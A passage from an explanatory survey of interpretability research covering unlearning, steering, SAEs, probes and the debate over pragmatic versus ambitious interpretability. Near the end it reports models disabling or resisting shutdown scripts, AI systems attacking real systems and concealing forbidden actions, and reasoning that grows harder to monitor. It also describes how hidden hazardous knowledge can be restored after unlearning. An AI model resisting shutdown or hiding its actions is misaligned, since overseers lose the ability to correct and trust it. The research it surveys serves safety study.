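If the supervisor watches 60 of 100 episodes and intervenes in 50, the burden is 1.6. If an edit reduces these numbers to 20 and 2, the burden falls to 0.24, a reduction of 85 percent. On Qwen2.5-3B, the restricted edit reduced the burden by 84 to 86 percent and met every criterion on three samples of data. On each sample, unrestricted fine-tuning failed to preserve necessary questions. The size of the reduction depends partly on the simulated supervisor. Since each intervention counts twice and can happen only in a watched episode, fewer interventions alone could reduce the burden by at most two thirds. The supervisor must therefore also have watched fewer episodes, which it does when it trusts the agent more.

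The result did not carry over to the other models. In three families, the restricted edit failed in a different way each time, and unrestricted fine-tuning did better. In Phi-4, the edit passed or failed depending on the random seed. Before running these tests, Zavattari and colleagues had written down a geometric rule to predict where restricted training would work. The rule failed on the first new model family, and a revised rule failed later, so they stopped looking for such a rule.

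The direct intervention worked in all five models, so the site does influence the output, and restricted training failed for some other reason. One difference is that steering moves one activation by a chosen amount, while fine-tuning restricted to certain layers can still learn any change there that fits the examples. That change also affects other tokens and other texts.

In an earlier case, three models often repeated a question that the user had already answered. They stopped when the surrounding program showed them their own previous question, so fixing the problem did not require changing the weights.

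### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

A weight edit can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Koltcov and colleagues had an AI agent edit a small mathematical model to raise BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference. On one group of differential equations, changing at most 0.0084 percent of the weights raised the score by 24 to 32 percent. The share of correct solutions did not change, because the edits only brought the notation closer to that of the references. On an emotion classification task, where the score measured correct labels directly, similar edits raised it from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45 out of 1.

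The same problem affects unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Developers commonly test it with multiple-choice questions about the knowledge and count a drop in accuracy as success. Shone and Dunlap examined published models trained with various methods to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

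The usual multiple-choice test counts only the letter the model chooses, so accuracy near chance could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that something prevents the model from using it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a second test that compared the probabilities of the full answers without asking for a letter. More than half of the models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. This test uses only the model's output probabilities, so it could have revealed part of the problem without any study of neurons.

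Examining the neurons helped explain how the knowledge was hidden. In some models, text about cybersecurity activated neurons that disrupted the rest of the computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In others, the right answer emerged in the middle layers, but neurons suppressed it shortly before the output. In a few models, restoring a small number of neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the right answers. This is the strongest evidence that the models still had the knowledge, because such a small change could hardly have supplied the answers itself.

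Tests that don't examine a model's internals also suggest that unlearning can leave information in place. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models which seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests gave different results when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other facts that could not be inferred from these returned to as much as 88 percent of its level before unlearning.

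Hiding knowledge can still be useful when people can access a model only through a service its developer controls. It gives much less protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then fine-tune the model or restore the neurons. A lasting change was supposed to be most valuable when the weights are public.

Developers can also decide where a model will store knowledge before it learns it. Anthropic and collaborators at AE Studio tested a method called GRAM, which adds groups of extra neurons to every layer, one group for each category of knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. When the model learns from text in a category, training updates only that category's group, which developers can later remove. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

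## When an accurate explanation does not show how to intervene

Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to certain layers does not show which layers to edit. Steering has a similar problem. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) looked for the layers that write a wrong plus or minus sign in mathematics, then tried to change the sign there. The search produced similar results in five open models, but the intervention's success rate ranged from 4 to 93 percent.

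### One wrong sign

In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B was computing the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which is a sum of products of the matrix's entries, each with a sign set by a fixed rule. The model wrote a minus where the rule requires a plus, did the rest correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83. The other task was integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a minus sign each time the model applies it.

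Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 solutions, some with a sign error and some correct. They used 1,000 exploratory cases to choose the layers, the steering direction and the pass marks for their predictions, and kept the other 2,253 for the final test. Before testing each model on its held-out cases, they recorded their predictions in a code repository. Of the 29 predictions with a pass mark, 23 passed. Five of the other six missed narrowly, and four of those five were for Gemma-3-27B, for which the researchers found better layers after they had fixed their choice.

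To locate the decision, they replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and applied the logit lens at every layer. They recorded the lead, the logit difference between the sign the model wrote and the other sign, and excluded cases with a final lead below 2. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70 to 100 percent of errors, depending on the model and task, and usually peaked just as late for correct signs. They then used direct logit attribution to identify two or three late layers in each model whose feed-forward blocks added most to the lead.

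The intervention acts on a direction u that separates the two signs. The researchers subtracted the readout vector for "+" from the one for "−", adjusted the result for the rescaling before the readout and gave it length 1. At two late layers, they changed the output h to

h′ = h − α (u · h) u

Setting α = 1 removes the component along u. Setting α = 3 reverses the component and doubles it, so a push of 2 towards minus becomes a push of 4 towards plus. The table shows the results at α = 3 on held-out cases, alongside the share of all determinant errors whose lead peaked late.

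| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Wrong minus changed, determinants | Wrong minus changed, integration | Correct minus changed, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 41% | 54% | 75% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 70% | 59% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 24% | 40% | 40% |

The 93 percent is based on only 14 cases. With the exploratory cases included, Llama's rate on integration was 21 of 26, or 81 percent. A random direction of the same size changed one of 923 wrong minus signs across all five models, so disturbing the model in general does not explain the effect.

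The intervention also changes minus signs that are correct. If Llama wrote 100 minus signs in determinant problems and 10 were wrong, the intervention would change three or four of the wrong signs and about 88 of the right ones, at the rates in the table. This is because the direction represents "minus" but not whether the minus is correct. Agarwal and colleagues also replaced activations in faulty solutions with the average activations from correct solutions that had the same written sign. This repaired 8 of 189 errors at Llama's layer 79 and none at layer 77.

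These results suggest that the search found where the model writes the sign rather than where the error arises. As Gao and Gao warn, with direct logit attribution, credit goes to whichever component wrote last. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an earlier mistake would be visible in the middle layers, but the logit lens may be unable to read it there. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B on sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". A small nonlinear probe recovered the next item with 91 percent accuracy at layer 5, while the logit lens recovered nothing until about layer 18. However, the probe may have computed some of the answers itself.

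### Why Phi-4 resists

Phi-4's errors peaked late more consistently than any other model's, but the intervention changed almost none of them. Agarwal and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that the intervention would fail on this model, with thresholds based on the exploratory cases.

The main obstacle is the size of the lead. In the exploratory cases, Phi-4's median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, which makes the written sign more than 50 million times as likely as the other. Medians in the other models were mostly between 0.5 and 7.5. The intervention reduced Phi-4's lead to about 58% of its former size, but that would still leave a lead of 10.3 logits in the median case. The only two signs that changed in this analysis had unusually small leads of 3.5 and 3.75.

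Redundancy also makes the sign hard to change. Fifteen feed-forward blocks add to Phi-4's lead on determinants, and the two that the researchers steered supply only 19 percent of the total from such blocks. Replacing all fifteen blocks' outputs with their averages lowered the lead by just 1.34. Much stronger steering, with α = 12 at layer 37, changed 12 of 57 wrong signs. Even when the researchers calculated a separate strength for each case from its measured response, they changed only 5 of 10 signs on determinants and 2 of 6 on integration.

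Phi-4 is a weaker counterexample than the paper suggests. On held-out determinants, ablating the five layers the search selected lowered the lead by 0.19, while ablating five random layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. Subtracting the sign direction had a far larger effect at the selected layers than at control layers, so the selected layers write the sign, but no test showed that the sign depends on them. The case is good evidence that lens readings and attribution scores can be poor guides to controlling a model's output, but weaker evidence about circuits that ablation has confirmed.

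Agarwal and colleagues suggest that control depends on the type of layer. They expect steering to be easier with layers that always push towards minus, and harder with layers that strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. But Llama's layer 79 is their clearest example of a strengthening layer, and Llama had the highest success rate in the study. The size of the lead seems to predict control better, and a researcher can measure it in an ordinary run before steering. It is still an imperfect predictor, because the intervention changed three of Qwen's ten exploratory integration errors even though the ten had a median lead of 17.3.

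### Readable features and useful features

SAE features come with descriptions. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs whose features are easier to describe are also more useful for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well descriptions of the features predicted which new passages would activate them, and usefulness by the average steering score for 100 features from each SAE.

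Kendall's coefficient between the rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by usefulness for steering was 0.298. The coefficient is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE in a random pair was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The coefficient was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs but slightly negative among the densest.

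One likely reason for the weak relationship is that a feature's description usually comes from the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which detect a pattern in the text the model is reading, from *output features*, which promote particular words in the text it writes. For each feature, they apply the logit lens to its direction and list the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the increase in

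P = (1 − r/V) p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is that token's rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

A feature at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary", rather than writing about primary things in general. A feature for "hair" at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write the word itself, as in "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". Few features scored high on both measures, and high input scores were typical of the first half of the layers, while high output scores were typical of the last third.

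Selecting features by output score improves steering. In Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they compare their results with lower scores from earlier work, not with their own unfiltered run. The filter also drops every concept whose feature scores below 0.1, so the higher average applies only to the remaining concepts.

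Wang and colleagues select features by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes, regardless of which tokens the feature promotes. On Gemma-2-2B, the steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with this test. They report that the relationship between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this selection, with a coefficient of −0.07. But this coefficient compares an SAE's interpretability with its percentage gain from selection, not with how well the selected features steer. Because an SAE that already steered well had less to gain, the result does not establish that interpretability is irrelevant among the features that steer best.

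### Good detectors can be poor controls

A probe may detect information that later layers do not use, so detecting a feature does not guarantee control over the output. Galeone (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction that perfectly separated real entities from made-up ones but lay about 83 degrees from the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. The cosine of this angle is 0.12, so moving an activation 10 units along the detecting direction moves it only 1.2 units towards refusal. For output format, by contrast, the same direction could be used both to predict whether the model would write plain JSON and to change whether it did.

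Rotating the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction produced refusals for 73 and 60 percent of the names in two new categories, although the two directions were still 68 degrees apart. Galeone therefore warns against using a direction's angle to the refusal direction to predict whether it can control the output. Many directions can separate the same two groups, and they make different angles with the direction that controls the output.

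Other researchers have had less success steering with directions that detect a behavior. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations in models of several designs and sizes, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports at most partial control over empathy, even when the researchers added or removed the direction that detected it at every layer. Neither result rules out that another direction would work.

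### Interventions that work without an explanation

An intervention can also succeed where the explanation is poor. In the sign study, Mistral's layers had the least clear role in errors, yet steering changed more wrong minus signs in Mistral than in any other model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a related case with function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming an object's colour, without examples in the prompt. Some of these vectors worked even though the logit lens could not read the answer from the model's activations. A stronger probe seemed to find the answer in six of these cases, but comparing it with a probe trained on shuffled answers indicated that the stronger probe had only memorised the answers.

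Testing can justify relying on an unexplained intervention for inputs like those tested. If the intervention works on 300 randomly chosen prompts without a failure, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1 percent, because a 1 percent failure rate would produce 300 successes in a row only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test gives no assurance about other kinds of prompts, or about other models, intervention strengths or outcomes.

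An explanation can help even when it does not show how to fix an error, because researchers can use it to identify new inputs that may cause trouble. The sign intervention succeeded in 13 of 14 attempts on Llama's wrong minus signs in integration, and someone who tested only those would have missed the damage to correct minus signs. Knowing that the direction is the difference between the readout vectors for "−" and "+" is a reason to test the correct ones too. Researchers may not find all the troublesome inputs this way. On determinants, the same intervention broke 42 of 53 correct plus signs in Mistral and none of 72 in Llama, and the roles that Agarwal and colleagues assigned to the layers do not readily explain the difference.

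A strength that works for one vector may also fail for another. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts at many strengths. Only 11 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model and the type of vector, expressed the concept and still responded coherently to the prompt. These averages include strengths that were far too low or too high, but the range that worked varied greatly between concepts. Vectors from probes needed strengths more than 20 times smaller in Llama than in the other two models.

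### Predicting whether steering will work

Billa tried to predict whether steering would succeed using only the logit lens. For 24 concepts, each with two possible classes of answer, Billa measured how often the lens gave the right answer at each layer, then steered with a difference of means and recorded how much the probability of the target answer rose. In five models, the rank correlation across concepts between the lens's best accuracy and the largest rise was 0.86 to 0.91. This is partly due to concepts for which both numbers were near zero, and without them the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

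The lens also helped to choose which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, a vector meant to turn London into Paris worked at layer 22, where the lens decoded some of the answers, but had no effect at the middle layer. A trained probe did not help with this choice because it was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

Billa's main tests all had single-token answers, which favours a method that checks whether an activation already points to the right token. The method can also miss other obstacles to steering. For example, the lens decoded Phi-4's signs clearly in late layers, but steering still failed there because the lead was too large. Conversely, function vectors can work where the lens decodes nothing.

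Fan and colleagues generated at most six tokens while steering the model toward a concept, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model. A classifier used the differences between the two sets of activations to predict whether the full answer would miss the concept, succeed or become incoherent. On new concepts, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, averaged about 0.7 across the three outcomes. They used these predictions to find good steering strengths without generating every answer in full.

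Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested whether a weak intervention predicts the effects of a stronger one. They built directions meant to raise or lower the probability of particular answers, steered with them at a strength of 0.1, and tried to predict the effects at 0.25 and 0.5. On 500 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, a predictor given the model's initial preferences and the steering method predicted whether steering would have the intended effect with an AUROC of 0.66. Adding measures of localization raised this to 0.68, and adding the response to the weak intervention raised it to 0.80. For predicting damage to related knowledge, the three AUROCs were 0.58, 0.57 and 0.84.

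The evidence supports using an explanation to choose where to intervene, then testing the intervention at low strength before relying on it. The test should compare the intervention with a random vector of the same size, and check whether it changes outputs that were already correct or answers to related questions that should stay the same. If the weak intervention does damage or barely changes the target output, trying another site is usually better than increasing the strength.

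Jing and colleagues automated a similar procedure and tried it on 100 held-out questions. Their program ran two trials at low strength, then either chose a strength or declined to steer. It declined in 39 to 45 percent of cases. Compared with using a fixed strength, this reduced damage to related knowledge from 6.0 to 1.8 percent when the goal was to make an answer less likely, and from 5.2 to 2.2 percent when it was to make an answer more likely. These figures measure shifts in the probabilities of prepared answers. When the models generated text freely, steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

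## Choosing between internal methods and simpler ones

A developer who finds an intervention on a model's internals that works still has to ask whether prompting or fine-tuning would have worked better. Researchers have compared these options directly since late 2024, mostly on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For steering, prompting has usually worked best.

### Direct comparisons

In November 2024, Bhalla and colleagues took four tools for reading activations (the logit lens, the tuned lens, SAEs and linear probes) and used each of them to steer. With an SAE, the decoder turns edited features back into an activation. Lenses have no decoder, so the researchers built one. They raised the score of a chosen token i to

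z_i′ = α · max(z)

where z is the list of scores from the lens. With α above 1, the chosen token gets the highest score on the list. They then computed the activation whose scores come closest to the edited list.

The closest activation can give logits far from those the researcher wanted. Take the activation (2, 1) and three tokens with the readout vectors A = (2, 0), B = (−1, 1) and C = (−2, 2). The logits are 4, −1 and −2. With α = 1.5, the researcher sets B's logit to 6 and leaves the others alone. No activation gives 4, 6 and −2, because C's logit is always twice B's. The closest match is (2, 2.4), which gives 4, 0.4 and 0.8. B's logit is still below A's, and C's has risen twice as much as B's. A real vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has numbers, so editing one token's logit usually changes others too.

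The same α has different effects in different methods, so Bhalla and colleagues compared the methods when each changed the activation by the same amount. They used GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and ten topics, each a word or short phrase, such as "snow" or "New York". Llama3.1-8B scored the coherence of the text, and the researchers checked its scores against human ratings and a grammar checker.

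The logit lens generally brought in the topic more often than the other methods did for the same size of change. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes and steering vectors had learned accidental patterns and that many SAE features had wrong labels. The test also favours lenses, because a lens translates activations into words and the topics were words. The researchers describe the task as the easiest setting, and so a kind of upper bound on what the methods can do. Even in this setting, steering often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better.

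In AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), prompting was the best method for steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and fine-tuning was second. SAEs did worse than several simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that, for the prompting method, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include a concept, such as baseball, in every response, and this instruction goes before an ordinary request such as "Write a poem". They remark that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. That is a fair point if the question is how well SAEs capture a model's concepts, but it matters less to someone who only wants to control the output.

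#### The rebuttal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs by using poorly chosen features. AxBench relied on existing labels, which language models had written. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to concepts with labelled data instead, using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. If a feature is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens, it counts as predicting a tag. The match between feature and tag is

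F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature finds, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts it flags. With w = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score, which tends to be higher for common tags. The researchers chose w to score each feature as if its tag appeared on one post in 1,000.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature responds to 80 of them and to 40 other posts. Its ordinary F1 is 160 / (160 + 40 + 20) = 0.73. The tag appears on 1 in 100 posts, which is ten times the rate of 1 in 1,000, so w is about 10 and the corrected score is 0.27.

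Jørgensen and Hansen kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features that scored very low on Arad and colleagues' output score, and took the 50 best pairs. They tuned the procedure by hand on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B with seven of the forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums. Steering with the selected features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but prompting was still better. Features from both sparse and dense SAEs could steer the model, although Wang and colleagues' results had suggested that sparse ones would work better.

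The rebuttal shows that much of the SAEs' poor result came from the choice of feature. It is less clear that a developer would gain from using SAEs. The procedure keeps the concepts that the SAE represents best, so a developer who starts with a particular concept may find no good feature for it. It also needs labelled posts, and a researcher could use those to compute a difference-of-means vector without training an SAE.

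How steering compares with prompting also depends on what one wants to change. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering did slightly better than prompting on personality traits but much worse on imitating public figures.

#### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Every feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can steer a model with that vector without training anything. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models in November 2026. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automatically generated descriptions, and the words their vectors promote according to the Jacobian lens. The chosen vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

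Trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better than the neurons do, but the neurons generally outperform searches for keywords or similar passages. The neurons are therefore most attractive when no labelled examples exist yet. Once there are a few thousand, a linear probe like the one Smith and colleagues trained also requires few resources.

### What the comparisons leave out

Steering methods differ in how much computation they add to each run, which steering scores don't measure. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. Adding a vector at one layer takes about 4,000 more, and an SAE with 65,000 features takes about half a billion more, or 3 percent. A 200-token prompt doubles the text the model has to process if the question and answer also total 200 tokens, although a service can store and reuse part of that work. Fine-tuning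 adds no computation to runs once the new weights are in place.

Prompting takes less preparation than using a steering vector. A user can write an instruction in a few minutes and revise it after reading the result. A steering vector requires example texts, a search for the right layer and strength, and access to the model's activations, which most users of commercial models don't have.

The comparisons also assume a cooperative user. Bhalla and colleagues used open-ended prompts that left room for any topic, and AxBench used ordinary requests. In practice, a user may try to get a model to recommend competitors after the company has instructed it not to. The company's instruction is text in the prompt, and other text can outweigh it, as the attackers' hidden instructions usually did in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiment. A program adds a steering vector whatever the user writes, but the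 user's text can outweigh that too. If the vector adds 3 to a logit difference and the user's text subtracts 5, the net effect is 2 in the user's favour. How well each method works with a cooperative user doesn't show how often a user can override it, so a developer has to test that separately.

Prompts cannot make some kinds of changes. Instructions, like steering vectors, are not included when a model's weights are published. A prompt also can't change one internal state while the text stays the same, as activation patching does. Instructions can also backfire. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested may make it suspect that it is. Anthropic used a steering vector to reduce this suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) uses this case as its main example.

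Finally, a benchmark for control doesn't measure whether a method reveals why a model behaved as it did. In most conversations, an instruction to answer in English might have stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from switching languages. But finding the mismatched training examples gave its developers a cause they could fix.

Explaining why a model behaves as it does does not always require its internals. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. Methods that use the internals of such a large model require a lot of resources, so the researchers first read its written reasoning. This suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took precedence over everything else, the model always complied,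 and they ended the investigation without using its internals.

### The pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's team presents this investigation as an example of how to do research in general. The team pursued complete reverse engineering of neural networks until about 2024. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of future, more general AI, and tries the simplest methods first: prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning. It recommends designing something more complicated only after these have failed.

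The team measures progress on *proxy tasks*, objective tests that stand in for a larger goal. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when they notice they are being tested, a proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it. The proxy task has to represent the goal well, because a lie detector that responds only to statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely.

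The team's main argument for proxy tasks comes from its work on SAEs. For much of 2024, the team tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. It succeeded, but could not tell what the improvement meant because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more when Smith and colleagues compared SAE features with ordinary probes, because this task had a clear outcome and the result contradicted the team's prediction.

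Google DeepMind also thinks complete understanding is a long way off. Larger SAEs keep revealing new concepts in what smaller ones failed to reconstruct, and self-repair makes the results of causal tests harder to interpret. The team thinks a network has some clear structure that drives its main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team's successes came from studying the clear structure. In a companion essay, the team argues that researchers can have a large impact without near-complete understanding.

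The team argues that the next researcher to choose a project would probably do more good with a practical one than an ambitious one. It does not want ambitious research to stop, but it argues that ambitious projects should also have to show results on tasks. The team wants research to produce benefits within about ten years, so someone willing to wait longer has less reason to agree.

### The case for complete understanding

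Leo Gao replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, gives two reasons for trying to fully understand how neural networks work.

One argument for internal methods is that behavioural tests may not distinguish between the hypotheses that matter most, such as whether a well-behaved model is well-intentioned or scheming. Gao compares such tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment yields little information and the results can mislead. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who start using one often discover several wrong assumptions at once.

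The other reason concerns future models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working at any time. If researchers know why it works, they can judge whether the reason still holds in a new model, and may get a warning before the method fails. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break eventually.

Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation left out the feed-forward blocks. By 2025, Gao and colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also somewhat stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training text,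 while the earlier work used averages over texts from the same task.

These small circuits come from models trained from scratch to have few connections, so the comparison with GPT-2 is loose. Gao expects the technique to extend to existing models but has not shown that it does. Even in the sparse models, a randomly chosen neuron is much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. By the strictest measures available, every existing interpretability method scores zero. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, though it also indicates how far the field is from its goal.

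A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal makes sense, because a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. The commenter argues that taking one question at a time doesn't help, since answering it with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If researchers settle for answers that are more reliable than today's, the ambitious programme starts to look like the pragmatic one. The commenter still wants the ambitious research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different systems.

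### Whether control displaces understanding

The dispute had been building since the summer of 2025. A workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference, took as its theme "actionable interpretability", the idea that interpretability research should lead to something people can do. In *Is interpretability for control or for science* (July 2025), one participant recounts that someone asked a panel how to make the field more useful to other AI researchers, and a panellist answered that those who didn't care about scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, though the panel then gave more moderate answers.

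In the opening talk, the researcher Been Kim distinguished interpretability, which helps people understand knowledge that a machine has and they lack, from controllability, which brings the machine's representations closer to human ones. By these definitions, a method could be excellent for interpretability without changing the model.

The participant's essay adds that the person who can usefully act on an explanation may work outside AI. In one medical dataset, a simple, readable model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia. A doctor can see that this is a correlation and that asthma isn't protective. A steering score would not measure the value of this discovery, which depended on an expert reading the explanation. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) described the field's mood in August 2025 as awkward, with success stories multiplying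 while many outsiders remained sceptical or dismissive.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) turns the worry into an argument against Google DeepMind's programme. It distinguishes learning how a model works from improving a chosen metric. When judged by the metric, research that uses internals competes with prompts and fine-tuning, which are faster and cheaper. The paper argues that the projects that survive will be those that beat these simpler methods, whether or not they taught anyone anything, and that improving the metric will eventually become the only recognised form of progress.

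The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder. Its descriptions do not show which part of an activation produced which statement, so they explain little about the mechanism. They can also describe thoughts that the activation does not contain, which makes them risky for monitoring. The author concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

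Google DeepMind had partly anticipated this objection, since a proxy task can test understanding. One of its examples is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues later ran a test of this kind, and autoencoder descriptions did not improve the predictions. The test revealed a lack of understanding, which counts against the claim that metrics must hide it. But the critic's concern about incentives remains, because research that does well on a fair test of understanding and poorly on control may still not get funded.

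Another critic, commenting on Google DeepMind's essay, goes further and doubts that researchers can plan important discoveries around their uses. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and a ten-year limit might have put them off. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. But it thinks researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it.

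### The evidence on which they part

Both camps accept that current understanding is partial but has been useful. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) says each camp is right about something important and misses something. The camps' main factual disagreement is about how well a fix that nobody fully understands will work in new cases.

There is good evidence that a fix that works in one model often fails in another. Google DeepMind's instruction about shutdown worked every time on Gemini, but the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with it. Google DeepMind had no access to those models and could only guess why. The intervention on wrong signs worked in several models but almost always failed in Phi-4. Interventions that work separately can also fail when combined. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered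 a model well towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt built the vectors to do this, so the result doesn't show how often it happens, but it is a reason to test interventions together if they will be used together.

This supports Gao's premise but not yet the conclusion. Today's explanations also fail to carry over to new models. Zavattari and colleagues' geometric rule for predicting where restricted training would work failed on the first new family of models. Gao would answer that such rules fall far short of full understanding. The best evidence for the ambitious programme would be a case where researchers used a mechanism worked out in one model to correctly predict a failure in another that ordinary tests had missed. Gao argues from experience with software and gives no such case. Hewitt, responding to the same kind of surprise, instead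 advises researchers to rely on strong evaluations rather than on attractive theories of how networks represent concepts.

They also interpret slow progress differently. Google DeepMind sees reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing, while Gao sees circuits shrinking from over a thousand parts to a handful. Both descriptions are accurate, but the errors are in SAEs for ordinary language models, while the small circuits are in models built to be easy to understand.

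Anthropic had long been the best-known organisation pursuing the ambitious programme. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that its interpretability team had moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misbehaviour that models do not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted actions. It still does some basic science, including research that describes a model's thinking at a higher level than individual components.

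Google DeepMind emphasised disappointing results from ambitious research and the strength of simple methods, whereas Lindsey emphasises that one of those methods, reading what a model writes, is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was thinking when it acted, but they may not be able to learn this from its own account.

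The change at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that complete understanding is impossible, and stronger evidence that demand for partial understanding has grown. The change also limits what a developer can conclude from the steering benchmarks. Prompting beat steering at putting baseball into a poem, which anyone can check by reading the poem, but it has no such advantage when a developer wants to know whether a model is concealing something.

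### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down which outputs should change and which should stay the same, and collect prompts of both kinds. Include users who push back, if the real users might.
2. Try an instruction, then an instruction with examples. If the results are good enough and you control the prompt, stop.
3. If the change has to survive without the prompt, or in weights that other people will run, fine-tune the model or edit its weights. Then test whether someone can easily undo the change.
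4. Steer if you need to adjust the strength, switch the effect on and off, or change the model's state without changing the text. Begin with a difference of means, and compare it with the best prompt as well as with a random vector.
5. To detect a property you can name, train a probe on labelled examples, or look for a suitable neuron if you have none. If you don't know what to look for, read the model's reasoning first, then use SAE features or descriptions of activations to suggest hypotheses.
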